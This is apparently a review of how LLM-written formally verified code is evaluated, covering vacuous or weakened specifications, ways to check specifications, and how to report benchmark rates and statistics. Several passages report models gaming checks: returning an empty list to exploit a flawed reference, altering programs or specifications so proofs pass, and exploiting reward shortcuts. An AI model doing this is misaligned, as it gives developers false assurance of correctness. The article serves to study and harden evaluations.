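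Honest attempts did worse than this function would have. Dougherty and Mehta gave a person ten hours for sample 23. The person needed all ten hours to write a real solution and finished none of the proofs. Claude also wrote a real solution, but failed to prove the second theorem in 100 rounds of attempts.

For their best subset of 1,083 tasks, Dougherty and Mehta searched for counterexamples with random inputs and dropped any theorem for which they found one. This removes false theorems but not trivially true ones, such as "the cost is at least 0". They acknowledge that some theorems may be vacuous or may not cover everything one would want. When they sorted a sample of Claude's successful proofs by hand, ten proved only that a natural number isn't negative, while nine were nontrivial.

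### Verified programs with no postcondition

FVAPPS had theorems to prove, but a verifier can also accept programs that have no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 2025 pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each HumanEval problem. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition.

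Without a postcondition, Dafny still checks that a program terminates and doesn't, for example, read past the end of an array, but it doesn't check whether the answer is correct. Claude wrote programs without postconditions, probably because the example program in the pipeline's prompt has none. Like the example, Claude's programs put their tests in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs.

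Most of the programs (92.6%) passed HumanEval's tests, but only 77.4% passed the larger HumanEval+ suites, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed a test.

Vempaty and colleagues also applied a stricter check, which only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed. It requires at least one postcondition to name a predicate or function from a separate specification file. For `largest`, the two files could look like this:

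```
// specification file
predicate IsLargest(xs: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m in xs && forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= m
}

// program file
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires xs != []
  ensures IsLargest(xs, m)
```

The check is meant to stop a model from ignoring `IsLargest` and proving something easier, such as `ensures m >= 0`. It takes under 10 milliseconds because it compares only names, but this means it can wrongly reject or accept a program. It would reject the program if the last line spelled out the whole condition instead of naming `IsLargest`, even though the proof would establish the same thing. It would also accept a version where the body of `IsLargest` is just `true`, which any result satisfies.

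So the 1.9% doesn't measure how many proofs were meaningful. That share could be anything up to 5.3%, the share of accepted programs with any postcondition. The 94.7% with no postcondition is a more reliable figure, since it doesn't depend on where a programmer writes the condition. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric, not the pipeline, for the mismatch.

The paper's own pipeline applies the check to every component of a program. The pipeline wrote Rust programs, and those it had fully verified were then run against hidden tests. On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 problems, 124 of 1,080 verified programs (11.48%) failed. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

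A bad specification is only one possible cause of these failures. The others include:

- mistakes in how the components fit together
- mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust
- faults in the wrapper code that passes test inputs to the program
- wrong expected outputs in the tests
- limits on time or memory

Vempaty and colleagues don't say how many failures each cause explains. Resource limits alone could explain many of them, as they did for AxDafny's verified programs. Counting wrong answers separately from timeouts would help show how many.

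The verified VeriContest programs that also passed the hidden tests give better evidence of bad specifications, since only 40.7% of them had specifications that VeriContest's own checks accepted. In an example from Xie and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, but proved only that the result has two entries.

### How specifications get weaker

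A model that has to satisfy a verifier can fix the proof or weaken the specification. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the specification is weakened. A model wrote C programs with specifications, and the verifier Frama-C checked the proofs. A second checker then compared each accepted specification with the English requirement. Frama-C accepted 298 of 435 programs, and the second checker rejected 51 of those.

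Wang, Sun and colleagues call 17 of the 51 "shell-only", meaning that the specifications cover things like memory safety, the range of the result or which variables may change, but nothing specific to the task. A shell-only specification of `largest` might require that the function reads only inside the list and modifies nothing.

The way the system repairs failed proofs turned out to matter a great deal. Normally it diagnoses the failure and changes only the specification and its supporting annotations. It rewrites the program as well only if the program seems to be the obstacle. Wang, Sun and colleagues also tried a version that skips the diagnosis and rewrites both after every failure. On the 70 tasks of FM-Bench, the results were:

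| Repair method | Accepted by Frama-C | Also matched the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis first | 61 | 56 |
| Rewrite both | 58 | 9 |

The verifier's results showed only that three fewer programs passed, but 46 of the 58 specifications had become shell-only, probably because deleting a clause is easier than proving it.

The second checker is lenient, so a stricter standard would reject more than 51. It accepts a specification that covers only one branch or direction of the requirement. The weak specification of `largest` would probably pass, because it relates the result to the elements of the list. The checker also relies on a language model to match clauses with requirements. A human auditor agreed with 290 of its 298 decisions, but in four of the other eight cases the checker had accepted a specification that contradicted the requirement.

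Specifications can also go wrong when a model is given a faulty program while writing them. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied specifications that models wrote for incorrect C programs and found that some let the incorrect program pass verification. In most of these cases, the program had misled the model, rather than the specification being merely too weak. For GPT-5.4 mini, 17 specifications were misled and 12 were weak in one group of programs, and 21 were misled and 13 were weak in another. For the buggy `largest`, a misled specification might require the result to be 0 when every element is negative, which is precise and provable but wrong.

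### Running the specification

Tests can check a specification as well as a program, as they did for CLEVER's references. One way is to turn the postcondition into a program that answers true or false, then run it on right and wrong outputs. For the weak postcondition of `largest` and the list [3, 1, 2]:

| Output | Should the postcondition accept it? | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No |
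| 6 | No | Yes |

Only a wrong output above the true maximum, like the one in the last row, exposes the fault, so the choice of wrong outputs matters. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which paired numbers should have no common factor greater than 1. The model's specification required only that the numbers aren't both even. Testing it with the wrong pair (2, 4) would not reveal the error, because the specification correctly rejects that pair, but it wrongly accepts (3, 6), which share a factor of 3.

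Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe to do this for VeriContest. To get wrong outputs, they had a language model write subtly broken versions of each correct program, made small automatic changes to the program, and altered the right outputs directly. Post2Exe could translate 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those accepted a wrong output. One of the 60, for the binary search problem, accepted [-9, -8] as a pair of positions.

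Human experts had already reviewed the specifications and corrected 45 of them, and Verus had accepted the proofs. Running the postconditions still found more faults than the experts had.

The other 152 postconditions use features that a program can't easily run, such as a "for all" with no upper limit. Two reviewers checked each of these by hand, and 13 more turned out to be too weak. The reviewers initially disagreed on 21, of which 10 were faulty. One of these, from a problem about using up tomato and cheese slices, required that a solution exist if the program returns two numbers. It didn't require the converse, so a program could satisfy it by returning an empty list even when there was a solution.

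The empty list is a surprisingly common loophole. *A benchmark for vericoding* describes a CLEVER problem that asks for a sorted list without repeats. Its reference requires, for every $x$:

$$x \in result \;\Leftrightarrow\; \big(x \in input \,\land\, x \text{ occurs once in } result\big)$$

If the result is empty, both sides are false for every $x$, so the condition holds. A model exploited this by returning the empty list.

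Dafny can check a specification against a test without running anything. When one method calls another, Dafny knows only the specification of the method being called and ignores its code. So with the weak specification, these lines fail to verify even if the code of `Largest` is perfect:

```
var m := Largest([3, 1, 2]);
assert m == 3;
```

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used test assertions to check specifications for 110 Dafny programs. The tests exposed every specification defect in the study, including some in programs whose proofs had succeeded. In a few cases, exposing them required extra statements that were supposed to fail. The result depends on the tests being good enough.

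### What the tests miss

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared tests with equivalence proofs on a much larger scale. Several language models, all old by current standards, wrote specifications and proofs for 762 Rust functions, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the results. Tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted specifications. Of those that passed every available test, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

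A failed equivalence proof doesn't show that two specifications differ, because the solver may have stopped without reaching an answer. Of the accepted specifications, 42.3% passed every check. A counterexample or a proof of vacuity showed a definite problem in about 24%, and the evidence on the remaining third is inconclusive. Only 104 specifications were vacuous in the strict sense, so specifications that require too little seem to be a much bigger problem than ones that require nothing, at least when the prompt asks for a specification.

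To find out what tests miss, Wang and colleagues took specifications that they had proved equivalent to the reference and changed each one in a known direction:

| Change | Specifications | Detected by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Weaker precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Weaker postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| Stronger postcondition | 72 | 0 |

The zero arises because the right outputs in the tests come from a reference program, so they include only one right answer per input. Suppose a function may return the position of any largest element, but the specification demands the first one. If the reference program always returns the first, every test agrees with the specification. A correct program that returns the last position would fail verification, and no test would show that the specification is too strict.

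Comparing the specification with a correct reference would reveal this, but references can be faulty too, as half of CLEVER's were. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 suspicious references among their 762 tasks, and reviewers judged 36 of them probably defective. After one reference was repaired, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to it. So when many separately written specifications disagree with a reference in the same way, the reference is worth checking first.

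### Looking for a second answer

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) presents a way to check specifications without a reference or a list of right answers, by testing whether a specification allows two different outputs for the same input. The weak specification of `largest` does, because both the correct function and one that returns the sum of absolute values satisfy it, and on [3, 1, 2] they return 3 and 6. Readers can confirm this by verifying both programs against the specification and running them.

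To find such pairs, their tool makes small changes to a verified program, a form of mutation testing. It keeps the changed versions that still verify and runs them on generated inputs until one gives a different output. To show that a specification allows only one output, the tool has Dafny prove from the specification alone that two calls with the same input must return equal results.

Silva and colleagues determined whether the specification allows more than one output for each of the 3,910 methods in their dataset, 91.3% of them automatically. Many of the methods came from a benchmark for which a language model had written one strong and one weak specification per problem. In files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications that the benchmark labelled strong allowed more than one output. One of these, for a function that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, requires only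 that the answer isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 satisfies it even when the ladder needs 462 extra rungs.

People did better at labelling but still made mistakes. In a second benchmark, 19 of 218 methods had a specification that people had labelled strong even though it allowed several outputs.

A specification can correctly allow several outputs, as CLEVER's problem 30 showed. It can also be wrong even if it allows only one. If the full specification of `largest` had $m \leq x$ instead of $x \leq m$, it would describe the smallest element. Each list has only one smallest value, so the search for a second answer would find nothing. A test with the input [3, 1, 2] and the correct output 3 would expose the mistake.

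### Can intent be formalised?

Each of these automatic checks compares a specification with itself or with something else that a person or a model wrote. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can ultimately determine whether a specification is right. The paper's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Both readings have a clear specification, and a model could write and verify a program for either. If the specification, program, tests and reference all follow the wrong reading, they will agree with each other and the user will still get the wrong program.

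Lahiri proposes formalising as much of the user's intent as the job requires, starting where a misunderstanding is most likely. TiCoder does this by generating several programs from one request, looking for inputs on which they produce different outputs, and asking the user about those inputs. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has decided that the result shouldn't contain repeats.

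In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-generated programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems. The method can also miss errors that all the programs share, because it asks users only about inputs on which the programs disagree. If every generated version of `largest` started its running maximum at 0, they would all wrongly return 0 on [-2, -7], and TiCoder would not ask about that input.

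Sometimes there is no intent to discover. Someone who asks for the largest element of a list may never have thought about the empty list. The precondition in the specification of `largest` excludes that case, but the user might have preferred an error message or a default value. Writing the specification then means making a decision the user hadn't made. For larger software, it isn't always clear what to write down. Lahiri lists as an open problem what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline, or for code that responds to events as they arrive. For ordinary bug fixes, the SWE-Proof audit found that models' specifications most often omitted part of the task.

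People who review a specification can miss its faults. Lahiri gives the example of a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled strong. It requires everything in the result to be in both lists, but it doesn't require the common elements to be in the result, so the empty list satisfies it. Testing the specification exposed the fault. Users can judge a concrete output more easily than a formula, so a tool that finds a second allowed output, such as 6 for [3, 1, 2], could ask the user whether it is acceptable.

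## How should the rates be reported together?

A program can pass its tests without a proof, or have a proof and fail its tests. It can also pass its tests and have a proof even though the specification leaves out most of the task. A single percentage doesn't distinguish these cases, but a short set of rates can if they share a denominator and are reported with a few facts about the run.

### One denominator for every stage

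Vempaty and colleagues applied three checks in turn to programs from their own pipeline, VCG. It is a team of agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, that write a specification, a program and a proof in Dafny and then translate the program into Rust. VCG made ten attempts at each of 687 LeetCode problems from VeriContest:

| Stage | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
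| Attempted | 6,870 | 100% | |
| Fully verified | 1,545 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Also passed the hidden tests | 1,316 | 19.2% | 85.2% |
| Also passed the specification check | 535 | 7.8% | 40.7% |

The third column is the one to report because its rates share a denominator, so a reader can subtract one from another. Failed tests lower the rate by 3.3 points, and inadequate specifications lower it by another 11.4.

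The rates in the last column are *conditional*, because each covers only the attempts that passed the previous stage. They need that label because a reader might otherwise compare VCG's 85.2% with GPT-5.5's 97.5% on VeriContest's coding task. GPT-5.5's rate covers every problem, while VCG's covers only the programs it had already verified and checked against the examples in the problem description.

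Conditional rates can badly distort a comparison between systems. On Stanford's VeriBench, a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a file that compiled for 31% of tasks, while every file from the Codex agent compiled. Among files that compiled, the single call proved an average of about 91% of the theorems in each file, and Codex proved 24%. If files that don't compile count as zero, the averages are 28% and 24%.

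The denominator should also include tasks for which a system produces no answer. Codex's 100% compilation rate covers only the 165 of 176 tasks for which it produced an answer. Counting the other 11 as failures lowers the rate to 93.8%.

The losses between stages depend on the order of the checks, although the final 535 doesn't. VCG's programs went through the specification check only if they had passed the tests, so the 11.4-point loss excludes any bad specifications among the 229 programs that failed the tests.

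A rate per attempt also differs from the share of problems solved. The 535 successes could come from as few as 54 problems, if VCG succeeded on nearly every attempt at each, or from as many as 535. The share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts could therefore be anywhere from 7.9% to 77.9%. Reporting pass@10 alongside pass@1 would give the actual figure.

### Tests against proofs

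A two-by-two table keeps the two kinds of evidence apart:

| | Passes every test | Fails a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof accepted** | Right on the tested inputs, and meets its specification on all allowed inputs (VCG: 1,316) | The specification, the translation, a resource limit or the test may be at fault (VCG: 229) |
| **No accepted proof** | Correct but unproved, or wrong on an untested input | Usually wrong, or too slow |

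The other 5,325 VCG attempts belong in the bottom row, but the counts above don't divide them by test result.

Programs in the top left have the best evidence of correctness, but that evidence is only as good as the specification. Of VCG's 1,316 programs there, 781 failed the specification check.

The bottom-left cell is the hardest to interpret. It could contain both the buggy `largest`, which passes HumanEval's tests, and the corrected loop with one invariant missing. More tests would expose some of the wrong programs, and a longer proof search would move some of the correct ones to the top left without changing their code.

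In the top right, the failing test usually helps to narrow down the cause:

- If the program ran out of time or memory, the specification probably doesn't limit either, as with AxDafny's slow programs.
- If the test's input violates the precondition, the theorem doesn't cover it. Either the precondition is too strong or the test is invalid.
- If the postcondition accepts the program's output, the specification is too weak, or the test insists on one of several right answers.
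- If the input is allowed but the postcondition rejects the output, the running program has contradicted its own theorem. The fault is then in the trusted base, for example in the translation to Rust, or in the code that runs the test.

For example, the function that returns the sum of absolute values fails a test on [3, 1, 2], but its postcondition accepts the output, so the specification is too weak. Running the postcondition on the test's expected output is also useful. If the postcondition rejects that output, the specification and the test conflict, and a person has to decide which is wrong.

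Programs that never ran should be counted separately, because a syntax error in a proof isn't evidence of whether the algorithm is correct. The bottom row is empty for AxDafny's evaluation because Breen and colleagues tested only verified programs, since Dafny by default doesn't build a file that fails verification. Dafny can also build without verifying, so evaluators could run the unverified programs and count how many were correct but unproved.

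### What has to accompany the rates

Readers need to know who wrote the specification. VCG proved 22.5% of its attempts against specifications it wrote itself, while AxDafny proved 56.4% of its problems against specifications that came with the benchmark. These rates would measure different things even on the same problems, because a system that writes its own specification can make the proof easier by specifying less.

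The origin of a benchmark's specifications also matters. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) used 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark and left out groups whose specifications were automatically formalised from documentation, translated from informal Python or taken partly from scraped code. But origin doesn't guarantee quality. Half of CLEVER's handwritten references were faulty, so a report should also state how the specifications were checked.

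Type-checking and passing tests need separate rows. CLEVER's ambiguous use of "compiled" left it unclear whether o4-mini's 134 programs had passed any tests.

The time and number of attempts a model is allowed can change its score more than switching to a new model does. Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 68.5% of DafnyBench with one attempt and 92.7% inside AxDafny, where it could revise its answers. The choice of model inside a system also affects the score. AxDafny verified 52 out of 100 easy problems in its own benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5 and 86 with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning.

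Giving two systems unequal numbers of attempts can change which one ranks higher. In the CLEVER audit by Sosso and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 59 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 56. Without the third prompt, which only Claude received, Claude solved 55.

A report should list the proof bypasses it forbids and describe the checks used to detect them. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes three checks for Lean. They reject a run if a target theorem has an unproved hole, if the agent changed the theorem's statement, or if the proof depends on an axiom from outside the benchmark. The first check also covers `apply?`, a command that searches for a useful lemma and can leave the goal open.

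These checks can greatly change the reported success rate. Zhong and Si built RVBench, a set of 755 proof tasks from four real Verus projects. On 179 tasks from one project, a parser library, the Verus verifier accepted 17 answers from a system that repaired its own proofs. In 6 of the 17, the model had altered the program or the specification, which left 11 successes. Counting every accepted answer would have given a rate of 9.5% instead of 6.1%.

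Reports should count disproved and infeasible tasks separately from proved ones, since adding disproofs to proofs raised several of the scores on VERINA. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 multi-module Lean projects, lets agents formally prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code is wrong, and it used these results to correct the benchmark. That seems better than treating a disproof as a solved task, because later systems then get a task they can solve. Until a task is corrected, a report can give both the rate over all tasks and the rate over those that reviewers consider sound.

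Finally, a report should state the version of the benchmark. Vempaty and colleagues compare VCG's 7.8% with the 5.51% that GPT-5.5 scored on an earlier version of VeriContest, which they describe as having 946 problems. Xie and colleagues have since expanded the benchmark to 1,006 problems. Their newer results by difficulty imply that GPT-5.5 solved 51 of 722 LeetCode problems, or 7.1%, which would reduce VCG's lead from 2.3 points to 0.7. Vempaty and colleagues warn that the budgets and repair procedures didn't match. The verifiers also differed, with Dafny used for VCG and Verus for GPT-5.5.

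VeriBench has 452 tasks in one Stanford conference abstract, 896 in another, and 884 in the full paper. All three give the same composite scores for the three main agents (0.42, 0.36 and 0.23), and the full paper explains that those scores come from only 176 items. Gloeckle and colleagues avoided this kind of confusion by giving their revised version of CLEVER a new name, Clever-Loom.

### How certain is a score?

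The CLEVER systems that solved 1 problem out of 161 scored 0.62%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

$$0.0062 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0062 \times 0.9938}{161}}$$

or -0.6% to 1.8%. A success rate can't be negative, and the formula works badly when successes are this rare. An exact method asks which true rates are compatible with the result. The lower limit is the rate at which a system would have only a 2.5% chance of solving one or more problems. The upper limit $p$ is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of solving one or none:

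$$(1-p)^{161} + 161\,p\,(1-p)^{160} = 0.025$$

The interval is about 0.02% to 3.4%. For the 59 problems solved in 2026, the same method gives 29% to 45%, so the difference between the years is much too large to be chance. The difference between 0 and 1 in the 2025 results is not meaningful. Small benchmarks also have wide intervals for mid-range rates. Vero's strongest configuration solved 27 of 43 projects (63%), with an interval of roughly 47% to 77%.

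These intervals treat the problems as a random sample from a larger set of similar ones. They don't account for faulty references or for variation between runs of the same model.

Repeated attempts also need care. VCG made 6,870 attempts, but ten attempts at one problem aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because an easy problem tends to produce ten successes. If $m$ attempts at a problem have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of attempts is

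$$\frac{6870}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 10$, the effective sample size is 6,870 when $\rho$ is 0 and 687 when $\rho$ is 1. The interval for VCG's end-to-end rate of 7.8% is 7.2% to 8.4% when $\rho$ is 0 and about 6% to 10% when $\rho$ is 1. Because $\rho$ can't be estimated without the results for each problem, the wider interval is safer when those results aren't available.

### Comparing two systems on the same problems

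If two systems tried the same problems, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Only the problems that one system solved and the other failed help to show which is better.

On VeriContest's end-to-end task, GPT-5.5 solved 68 of the 1,006 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 35. Xie and colleagues compared them with *McNemar's test* and report $p = 6.7 \times 10^{-5}$. Only one split of the problems fits that value and the two totals:

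| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved it | Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5 solved it** | 18 | 50 |
| **GPT-5.5 failed** | 17 | 921 |

If the two models were equally good, each of the 67 problems that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 17, in either direction, is

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{17}\binom{67}{i}\frac{1}{2^{67}} \approx 0.000067$$

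This is strong evidence that GPT-5.5 was better under these conditions. A report should also give the size of the difference, because even a tiny difference can be statistically significant on a large benchmark. Here the difference is 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 4.9.

A high p-value doesn't show that two systems are equal. When the models only had to prove supplied programs correct, GPT-5.5 scored 13.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12.9% ($p = 0.45$). They may still differ by an amount that the benchmark is too small to detect.

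Ten models also make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Xie and colleagues note that they didn't adjust for this. The result for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet would remain significant even after a strict adjustment, which divides 0.05 by 45 and gives a threshold of 0.0011.

Small differences between models can easily reverse when the set of problems changes. On the full VeriContest benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 36 problems end to end and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 35. On the 300-problem version that Xie and colleagues offer for cheaper testing, Sonnet solved 8 and Opus solved 6.

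A paired comparison requires knowing which problems each system solved. These results can be published without giving away the answers to future models. Sosso and colleagues released the outcome for every CLEVER problem but replaced the generated programs and proofs with *hashes*, short codes computed from each file. They share the full files on request, and anyone can use the hashes to check that those files are the originals.

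### What four projects report

| | RVBench | AxDafny | VeriContest | VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main figure | Proof accepted, program and specification unaltered | Proof accepted, specification unaltered | Specification, tests and proof all succeed | Geometric mean of several factors |
| Denominator | All tasks | All tasks | All problems | Tasks with an answer |
| Tests of the program | None | On verified programs only | Required | Reference tests run only on the reference program |
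| Who writes the specification | Benchmark | Benchmark | Model | Model |
| Check on the model's specification | Not needed | Not needed | Comparison with a reference, by proof, tests or experts | Rating by a language model |
| Uncertainty in the main results | Not given | Not given | Intervals and paired tests | Not given |

VeriContest comes closest to a complete report, but its rates for code, specifications and proofs come from separate runs, so readers can't tell from them where a particular end-to-end attempt failed. Xie and colleagues partly address this by classifying the failures. For Claude Opus 4.7, 57.5% of failed end-to-end attempts were well-formed programs that Verus couldn't verify, while for Gemini 3 Flash, 94.6% had syntax errors.

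AxDafny's report is clear about what each figure covers, and only its secondary tests show that most of the verified programs were too slow. But its main comparison gives the system up to 20 attempts and GPT-5.5 only one, so it measures the combined benefit of the system and the extra attempts.

RVBench prints counts next to percentages, which lets readers catch errors. For example, one of its projects has 29 tasks, and Verus accepted 9 of one system's answers, but RVBench reports this as 30.0%, which is 9 out of 30.

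### One strict number or several?

A model can't easily raise its strict end-to-end rate by neglecting one stage. On VeriContest's binary search problem, Claude Opus 4.7 proved only that the result has two entries. GPT-5.5 wrote a much fuller specification, but Verus rejected two assertions in its proof. Claude would rank ahead on this problem if only accepted proofs counted, but the end-to-end score gives both models zero. Zero is the right score for someone who needs a verified program, so the strict rate is the better main figure for a ranking.

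But a developer can't tell from a score of zero whether the system needs a better proof, as GPT-5.5 did, or a better specification, as Claude did. A strict rate also provides little information when systems fail on nearly every problem, as they did on CLEVER in 2025.

The choice matters even more when developers use a score for training, because a model may learn any shortcut that raises it. Each rate has such a shortcut when used alone. A file full of `sorry` compiles, and a trivial specification is easy to prove. Among Vempaty and colleagues' Dafny programs for HumanEval, the test pass rate was 14 percentage points lower for the 86 programs with a postcondition than for the 1,539 without one. The comparison isn't controlled, and the 86 may have been written for harder problems. But if the postconditions caused some of the difference, rewarding a model for accepted proofs and passed tests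 would teach it to omit postconditions.

A strict reward removes many of these shortcuts, but a model may earn it too rarely to learn from it. Some training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing when they all fail. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, this happens in about 95% of groups of eight. A strict reward also trains the model to repeat a benchmark's mistakes, because a correct specification earns nothing if it doesn't match a faulty reference.

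VeriBench's score is an attempt at a compromise:

$$S = (C \times P \times T \times D_1 \times D_2)^{1/5}$$

$C$ is 1 if the agent's file compiles and 0 if it doesn't. $P$ is the share of its theorems with a complete proof, and $T$ is a language model's rating of how well they match the reference theorems. $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure whether the reference solution passes its own tests and has complete proofs. If any factor is zero, the whole score is zero, so perfect compilation can't make up for worthless theorems as it could in an ordinary average. Otherwise, improving a weak factor raises the score.

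Codex's average factors are 1.000, 0.237, 0.102, 0.921 and 0.570, which give a score of 0.417. Readers can easily mistake this for a 42% success rate. The last two factors describe the benchmark rather than the agent. Stanford ranks agents using a version of the score that omits these two factors, which lowers Codex's score to 0.289.

Averaging each factor before multiplying can also give a positive score to an agent that scores 0 on every task. Suppose an agent's files compile on two tasks. On the first, it proves every theorem it states, but none of those theorems match the reference. On the second, it states the right theorems but proves none of them. Each task scores 0, but the averages are $C = 1$, $P = 0.5$ and $T = 0.5$, and their geometric mean is 0.63. Scoring each task before averaging avoids this, and Stanford also releases scores calculated that way.

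Zhong and Si also measured how closely an answer's text resembled the reference answer, to detect gradual progress. The code with no proof scored 46.8, while the answers from their simplest system scored 46.3. A model trained with this measure as partial credit could have raised its score slightly by deleting its proofs.

A safer form of partial credit would reward a stage only when the stages it relies on have succeeded. A proof would get no credit unless the specification had passed its checks, so the model would no longer gain by weakening the specification. The model could still exploit faults in those checks, which is a reason to keep some tests and specification checks out of training and use them only for the final score.

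### A filled-in example

Here is VCG's run in this form. The ranges are 95% intervals, calculated by counting each problem only once, however many attempts VCG made at it.

| Item | VCG on VeriContest |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 687 LeetCode problems, from the version with 946 problems in all |
| Model and tools | Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny 4.10, translation to Rust |
| Attempts | 10 per problem, with repairs based on Dafny's feedback |
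| Author of the specification | VCG |
| Specification check | Comparison with the reference precondition, and the postcondition run on right and wrong outputs |
| Proof bypasses | Each component must have a postcondition that names a separately defined condition; this check doesn't catch `{:axiom}` |
| Disproved or infeasible tasks | No separate count |
| Type-checked | No separate count |
| Proof accepted | 1,545 of 6,870: 22.5% (19% to 26%) |
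| Proof accepted, tests passed | 1,316 of 6,870: 19.2% (16% to 22%) |
| Proof accepted, a test failed | 229 of 6,870: 3.3%, with timeouts and wrong answers together |
| No full proof | 5,325 of 6,870: 77.5%, not divided by test result |
| **End to end** | **535 of 6,870: 7.8% (6% to 10%)** |
| Conditional rate | 40.7% of verified programs that passed the tests also passed the specification check |
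| Paired comparison | None; the published GPT-5.5 result used a different verifier and budget |
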